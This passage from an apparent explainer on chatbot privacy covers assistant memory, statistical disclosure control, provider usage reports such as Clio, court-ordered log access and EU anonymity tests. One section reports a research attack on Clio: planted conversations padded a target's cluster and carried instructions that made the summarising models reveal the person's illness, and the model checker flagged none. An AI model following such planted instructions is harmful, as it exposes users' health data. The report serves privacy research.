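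The control replies suggest a better defence. They came from an assistant that never saw the sensitive records, so they could not disclose anything from those records. An assistant that set aside every user's health records before writing to a hotel would follow the same principle as an auditor who ignores the data. In the cases that InferPriv counts, this would not make the assistant miss any task requirement, because the researchers selected cases where the sensitive records contained none. In real use, some people would go without a refrigerator they needed unless the assistant asked them first.

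Huang and colleagues recommend both filtering the assistant's memory by what the task requires and asking the user for approval when a reply might reveal something sensitive. The filter would need to recognise indirect evidence, such as the tax record, as health information. Asking for approval works only if users understand what a recipient could infer, and people judging short texts in an earlier experiment did little better than chance.

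### Replies that add to the memory

Denning and colleagues assumed that nobody changes the database while an intruder queries it. But an assistant's memory changes with every conversation, and what the assistant says to its own user affects what it stores next. Kaneko and colleagues studied this effect in the simulations described earlier.

As in the earlier example of shift work, the assistant brings up a stored fact or hint, stores the user's reaction to it, and can then repeat the process with what it has stored. With memory on, 38% of the assistant's replies carried forward something about the user from an earlier session. Even a guess by the assistant can enter the memory this way if the user doesn't object.

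After 80 sessions, a model reading the stored record correctly inferred an average of 59% of the users' attributes if the assistant had consulted its memory, and 53% if it had not. Most of the exposure therefore came from the conversations, and consulting memory added about six percentage points. Both figures include guesses that would have been right without any record, but this affects them equally. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read the same records, the gap was about eight points.

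To test whether an assistant's mentions of an attribute lead to more mentions of it, Kaneko and colleagues continued simulated conversations for ten sessions past session 40. An editing model removed every mention of some randomly chosen attributes from the assistant's replies. Of the attributes it left in, 96 in 1,000 became newly inferable, compared with 58 in 1,000 of those it removed. Users' disclosures of exact values fell 2.3 times as much as the researchers had predicted from the effect of each mention on the user's next message. Each mention must therefore also have made later mentions more likely.

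Users have no good way to stop this. Correcting a false statement reveals the truth, refusing to discuss it makes sensitive guesses more likely, and ignoring it leaves the error in the record. The eight people in the pilot had agreed not to state their attributes directly. They let about 80% of the assistant's mentions pass without confirming, correcting or refusing them. For seven of the eight, at least one attribute they did not remember stating was correctly inferred.

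Restricting the assistant worked better than restricting the user. Kaneko and colleagues told two open models not to state, assume or ask about any of the attributes unless the user raised them first. For one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, the share of attributes inferred fell from 56% to 51%, close to the 50% inferred without memory. The replies were as helpful as before and kept most of the continuity that memory provides. Anonymising the users' messages or the stored summaries also protected users, but the assistant lost much of that continuity.

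The instruction was less effective against Kimi K3, one of the stronger readers, which inferred 62% of the attributes from the Qwen assistant's ordinary records, 58% from records made under the instruction and 53% from records made without memory. The instruction also leaves the memory in place, so anyone who obtains the record can still infer more than half of these attributes.

Query restriction in official statistics has no counterpart to this rule, because answering questions about Dodd's salary does not add information about her to the database. An assistant needs separate limits on what it tells other people and what it repeats to its own user.

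### Several sessions, recipients and askers

The restrictions that transfer best do not depend on what the assistant has said before. If every reply about the nurse's home gives no detail beyond the country, recipients learn nothing more by comparing those statements. If the assistant never consults her health records when it writes to others, no number of replies can disclose what only those records contain. These rules are crude and withhold some harmless details, but anything more flexible requires an audit.

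Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer name two main problems with query restriction in databases: keeping track of past queries takes work, and several people may pool their answers. Both problems are harder to solve for an assistant than for a database.

A database can list exactly which records contributed to each answer, but a reply in ordinary language has no such list, so an auditor has to estimate what a reader would conclude from it, both alone and combined with every earlier reply. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that even innocuous statistics contain small traces of the data behind them, and these add up. With just 20 replies, an auditor checking combinations separately would face 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The auditor could read all 20 together instead, but would then have to notice two related remarks made months apart.

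Researchers have barely begun to measure this. PDC-Bench tests one reply and one protected attribute at a time. Fujita and colleagues estimate that covering every pair of their four types of attribute would increase the number of conditions from 22 to 181 and the cost from about $3,100 to $48,000, and would still test only single exchanges. When they ran two models five times on the same inputs, 14% to 25% of the inputs produced a violation in some runs but not in others, so an assistant that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

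An auditor also needs a record of what the assistant has told each recipient. The auditor has to keep this record even after the user deletes a memory entry, because a recipient such as a hotel still has the message that used it. The record would need protection, as would the message history that an editing tool needs.

When recipients might pool messages, an auditor has to choose between safety and usefulness. Suppose a diabetic user's assistant asks an airline how to keep medicine cold and a restaurant about carbohydrates. With the invented figures used earlier, the airline would put the probability of diabetes at 23% and the restaurant at 9%. A company travel desk that received both messages would put it at 75%. A cautious auditor would treat all recipients as one reader and block the second question, although most airlines and restaurants never share information with each other. An auditor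 that judged each recipient separately would allow both questions and overlook what the travel desk could infer from the two together.

The assistant may not know who is asking, either. The manager and the colleague who received different lists of the nurse's dates could be friends who compare them, or one person writing from two addresses. A statistical office can require its users to register and can log all their queries in one place. But someone who wants to profile the author of a text can ask several chatbots one question each, or run an open model on their own computer, where nobody else keeps a log.

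Other people's assistants may also hold information about the nurse. Her mother might use one to plan monthly lifts to the clinic, and her manager might use another to arrange cover for the ward. Each assistant has its own memory and its own recipients, so even a complete audit of what the nurse's assistant says would miss what the others reveal.

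## Publishing statistics and transcripts of conversations

An assistant writing on behalf of one user cannot protect that user's privacy by combining their information with other people's. A provider that holds thousands of people's conversations can publish statistics about groups, much as a statistical office does. It can also release the conversations themselves, but then users' privacy depends largely on who may read them.

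### Thresholds, dominance and differencing

Suppose a chatbot's provider wants to publish how many messages users in three Scottish towns sent about arthritis drugs last month. These are its invented internal figures:

| Town | Users | Messages | From the most active user | From the second most active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 40 | 600 | 45 | 40 |
| Paisley | 6 | 200 | 170 | 10 |
| Greenock | 2 | 30 | 18 | 12 |

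Under a threshold rule, the provider withholds any figure that covers too few people. If the minimum is five users, it has to withhold Greenock's total, which covers only two. If it published the total, the user who sent 12 of the 30 messages could subtract them and learn that the other user sent 18.

Paisley has enough users, but one of them sent 85% of the messages. Under a dominance rule, the provider withholds a total if its largest contributors account for more than a set share, such as 75% for the largest one. Under the related p% rule, the provider withholds a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure too closely. The second most active user in Paisley can subtract their own 10 messages from the total and conclude that the most active user sent at most 190, which is within 12% of the actual number. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe dominance and p% rules as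 ways to choose which cells to suppress first. Counting users instead of messages avoids the problem, because each person then adds only one to the total.

Glasgow's total passes these rules. But suppose the provider later publishes the same figure for Glasgow users under 80, and it covers 39 users and 570 messages. Anyone who subtracts the second release from the first learns that the one user aged 80 or over sent 30 messages. This is called differencing. Neither release breaks a rule by itself, so the provider has to compare each new table with all the earlier ones.

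Differencing works only for someone who has both figures. In an example from the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, who form one team, together earn €480,000. Staff who can open the report can work out that the sixth earns €70,000, but outsiders can't.

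### How providers protect usage reports

AI companies publish reports on what people use chatbots for. Of these, OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* is the most like a table of official statistics. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), OpenAI removed personal details with an automatic tool, had models sort the conversations into fixed categories, and published only results that covered at least 100 users. Fixed categories keep users' own words out of the report. But OpenAI used five sets of categories, with up to 333 labels in a set, so a rare combination of labels could still point to one conversation.

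Anthropic's system, Clio, has no fixed list of topics. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. A model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. A program groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. The program drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and short description, again leaving out private details.
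5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

The third step is a threshold rule. On its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic does not specify the threshold and promises only that each insight represents "a meaningful diversity of users".

Tamkin and colleagues explain that k-anonymity and differential privacy are difficult to apply to rich descriptions, so they use several imperfect layers of protection and test the result. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. They counted as private anything that could identify even a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

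Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse. For those runs, Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The protections therefore limit what readers of the reports can learn, but not what Anthropic can learn.

Urania, a system from Google researchers, replaces these layers with differential privacy. It adds noise when it groups conversations and when it selects keywords for each group. A model then writes each group's description from the keywords alone. This limits how much any one conversation can change the report. Annamalai and colleagues point out that Urania's reports are considerably less useful, for example because they cover fewer topics, even when the privacy setting is weak. They also note that its guarantee covers a single conversation, so it is weaker for someone who has had hundreds.

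Anthropic has since changed Clio's name to Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for a model to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The teams received only cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic later published.

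### What a minimum cluster size guarantees

If a table has a minimum of 50 users, every figure in it describes at least 50 people. A model-written description of a cluster with the same minimum may still contain a phrase that applies to only one person in the cluster.

Suppose the Glasgow nurse is one of 60 users in a cluster of requests for help rearranging work around medical appointments. The model might write that users want help with messages to managers, "including a ward nurse who has monthly blood tests". If she had never used the chatbot, the count would be 59 and the phrase about her would not exist. By the counterfactual test, almost everything disclosed about her therefore comes from the phrase rather than the count.

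Her protection therefore depends on the models omitting such details. Annamalai and colleagues ran a local copy of Clio on 100 synthetic medical conversations. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, left the person's illness in 49% of its summaries, their gender in 53% and their age in 22%. Readers of a report never see these summaries, and later steps may remove the details, but Clio passes the summaries to the model that writes the descriptions.

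A minimum cluster size also gives little protection if the other members are fake. Annamalai and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the age, gender and one symptom of each of 100 people. The attacker planted similar conversations to bring a person's cluster up to the minimum size, along with instructions that made the models reveal the person's illness. When the system used Claude models, the attacker confidently named an illness for 17 of the 100 people and was right every time. A model guessing from the same background facts, without the report, was right about only four of those 17.

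In a further test with several families of models, the attacker extracted an illness from 163 cluster descriptions, and the models doing the final check flagged none of them. More than half of these descriptions received the best possible privacy score, partly because the checker treated age, gender and a common illness as harmless when each appeared without a name. This also weakens the evidence from Tamkin and colleagues' audit, which used the same scoring scale.

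Larger datasets made the attack harder. An attacker who knew five symptoms exposed 26 in 100 people when Clio analysed 1,000 conversations, but two in 100 when it analysed 100,000.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) calls this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Attackers would have to plant conversations before knowing the study's question or dates, and enough of those conversations would have to be picked in the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people who misuse chatbots already send enormous numbers of messages, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance.

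Random sampling seems a stronger defence than the minimum size. If a study includes one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample has to send about 49,000. Even then, the target's own conversation has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, however many the attacker plants. A provider that analysed every conversation would not have this protection, even if it kept the minimum size.

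Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. With ε at 25, the attacker's confident guesses were right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model. The formal guarantee offers almost no protection at this ε, since it allows one conversation to make a result about 72 billion times as likely. The noise still helped in practice because it sometimes added illnesses that nobody in the cluster had mentioned to the cluster's description. These errors mislead attackers, but also anyone who wants to know what users discuss.

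A minimum size also doesn't prevent group attribute disclosure, as in the village clinic's table. In a similar case, which Anthropic counts as a privacy harm, a report reveals something sensitive about the members of one recognisable congregation.

Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to find such problems in the pilot's results. They identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated wording from the software. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. Changing the descriptions addresses the nurse's problem more directly, since a larger cluster's description could still include a phrase about one person.

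The appendix also differs from statistical offices in how it treats withheld figures that readers can work out by subtraction. If a report on 100 conversations gives 70% low frustration and 29% medium, readers can tell that the remaining conversation was high. A statistical office would usually withhold a second figure to prevent this. Anthropic counts the inference as a harm only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person, which is reasonable as long as nobody knows whose conversations are in the sample.

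### Open datasets and donated histories

Aggregated results make mistakes hard to find. The three outside teams couldn't read the conversations to check whether a model had categorised them correctly. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations that researchers collected by offering free access to OpenAI's models. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories for Claude conversations, because those include less casual and creative use.

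Anyone can download an open dataset such as WildChat and apply any method to it, including methods developed after its release. Annamalai and colleagues note that WildChat's maintainers have removed several sensitive conversations, but this does not delete them from copies people had already downloaded. Redaction before release is not reliable either. Outsiders identified some of the scientists in interview transcripts that Anthropic had redacted and published.

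For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic tells participants that it may share their data with selected researchers or journalists, in line with choices they make during the session. It may also analyse several interviews with the same person together and combine them with summaries of that person's use of Claude. The choices give participants more control over who reads their answers, but each interview or summary added to a person's record makes them easier to recognise.

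In a data donation, users export their histories and give them to researchers for a stated purpose. Zaman and Garimella obtained their 1,057 histories this way, paying participants more than the local minimum hourly wage. But donors may not remember everything in a history that goes back to the day they opened the account. They also can't consent for other people. If the Glasgow nurse donated her history, she would also be sharing information about her mother and son.

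Researchers who keep donated data to themselves can rule out some uses of it. Zaman and Garimella asked their Indian participants about caste but chose not to test whether a model could infer it, because they feared this could legitimise caste profiling. If they had published the histories, anyone could have run that test.

### The Five Safes and output checking

Statistical offices that want researchers to work with detailed records often admit them to a secure research centre. Many centres plan this access with the Five Safes, a framework from the UK's statistical office. Its five questions can also be applied to chatbot histories:

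| Part | Question for a research centre | Example for chatbot histories |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Studying how people ask about arthritis, not looking for one patient |
| Safe people | Can we trust the researchers to follow the rules? | Trained researchers who have agreed not to identify anyone |
| Safe settings | Does the workplace prevent misuse? | A secure computer from which nobody can copy the histories |
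| Safe data | How much identifying detail remains? | Histories without names or account details |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results disclose anything? | A check of every table, description and quotation |

The third question is harder for conversations than for survey files. A centre can block web searches to stop researchers looking for the people in the data. But researchers may need a language model to analyse thousands of histories, and some models can identify people from a text without searching the web. A centre that provides such a model also provides some of the outside knowledge an intruder would need.

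Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer distinguish input control, which changes the data before anyone analyses them, from output control, which limits what researchers may publish from them. Output control lets researchers use accurate records, but somebody has to check the results. *Enhancing Statistical Disclosure Control using Large Language Models* (Rigaud, 2025) describes how CASD, a French secure data centre, supports its human checkers. CASD trained a program on experts' past decisions to accept or refuse files, and it now flags risky files for review. A language model helps by finding columns of headcounts, checking whether the counts meet the required minimum, and detecting free text.

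These checks work for tables of results from conversations, but a quotation always comes from one person, so no minimum count can make it safe. The checker has to judge whether a colleague or relative would recognise the writer, and these are the hardest intruders to simulate. Paraphrasing the quotation or asking the writer's permission would usually be safer.

Anthropic's pilot relied even more on output control. The company reviewed each team's plan, kept the conversations on its own servers, and had staff read every cluster description before sharing it. This protected users better than letting researchers read transcripts in a secure room would have, but it made errors in the model's categories harder to find. Anthropic found the process slow and demanding, which may limit how many studies it can support.

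### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

Courts also control data by restricting access. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A protective order limits who may see the conversations and how they may use them.

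To estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, the publishers need complete conversations, including many in which it reproduced nothing. Removing names leaves people's health, work and family problems in the text, so editing alone could not have protected the users. Their main protection is that only a limited group of lawyers and experts may read the conversations, and only for the case.

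The parties also have to trust the data. A statistical office seldom has a stake in what researchers find in its files, but OpenAI holds evidence that its opponents want to use against it. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked a federal judge in July 2026 to sanction OpenAI. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling at the start of November.

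### The EU's three tests of anonymity

EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so a provider has a strong incentive to show that its release qualifies. In 2014, European regulators proposed three tests, known as singling out, linkability and inference. The Board's draft of July 2026 refines them:

- **No record isolation.** The data contain no combination of values that belongs to only one person.
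- **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record to information about the same person from elsewhere.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person.

Data are anonymous if they pass all three. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the provider has to examine whether the failure makes anyone identifiable. The draft could change. The law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) notes that the consultation ran until 30 October 2026, while EU institutions were also discussing changes to the legal concept of personal data.

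Like the ICO, the EU's Court of Justice accepts that whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. But in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that an organisation collecting personal data must tell the people concerned who will receive the data, even if the recipient could not identify anyone. By that reasoning, a chatbot provider has to tell its users that it shares redacted conversations with a research centre, even if the centre could not work out who wrote them.

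A provider that publishes a dataset openly must consider everyone who might read it, including, on the Board's list, friends, colleagues, neighbours, journalists and criminals. The Board advises against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people, and expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of trying. A contract that forbids identification can support technical protection, but the Board does not treat it like a legal ban.

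The draft is especially strict about large datasets, because a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. If a provider publishes 10,000 histories and intruders can identify one writer in 1,000, ten people are identifiable. The provider then has to treat the whole file as personal data unless it handles those ten people's histories separately.

Google's search data are the closest precedent for releasing chat logs. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted contracts as part of the protection for data on users' clicks, even though it called these data highly unique. But the Board's chair, Talus (2026), sent the European Commission a letter with comments warning that the measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances. A chatbot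 provider therefore can't assume that the same measures would make its logs anonymous.

### Whether redacted conversations can pass the inference test

The Board calls an inference specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, the inference must also be able to affect that person's rights or interests and must draw on the released data, not just on general knowledge. To check this, the Board suggests the counterfactual comparison from the census dispute, which compares what can be inferred with and without the person's record.

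Suppose a provider publishes the Glasgow nurse's history after removing names and places. A model can still infer from the monthly blood tests that the writer has a long-term illness. This inference depends on her data, because nobody could draw it from the dataset without her history, and it could affect how an employer treats her. A colleague who recognises her shifts can tell that the history is hers, which makes the inference specific to her, so the history fails the test if colleagues are likely to read it. The inference is not specific for a stranger who can't narrow down who the writer is.

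Zaman and Garimella's model could infer most users' countries from filtered histories. This does not by itself mean the histories fail the test, because learning that an unnamed writer lives in Nigeria doesn't identify anyone. But the country could still help an intruder who combines it with other facts, so the Board tells organisations to examine whether harmless inferences lead to more specific ones.

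The test gives less protection to people whom a model labels wrongly, because the Board judges an identification technique by whether its results are accurate enough to distinguish people and treat them differently. A wrong label could therefore count as protection, as it does under CAP and RAPID.

Long redacted histories are unlikely to be anonymous if a provider releases them openly, because readers may include people who know the writers. The same histories may be anonymous to researchers in a secure centre who have no realistic way to identify anyone. A single message is more likely to be anonymous when released openly. If the nurse's request said only that she needed to swap Friday, few readers could infer anything about her. But if the provider edited a year of her messages in the same way and kept them together, the dates could still reveal a monthly appointment.
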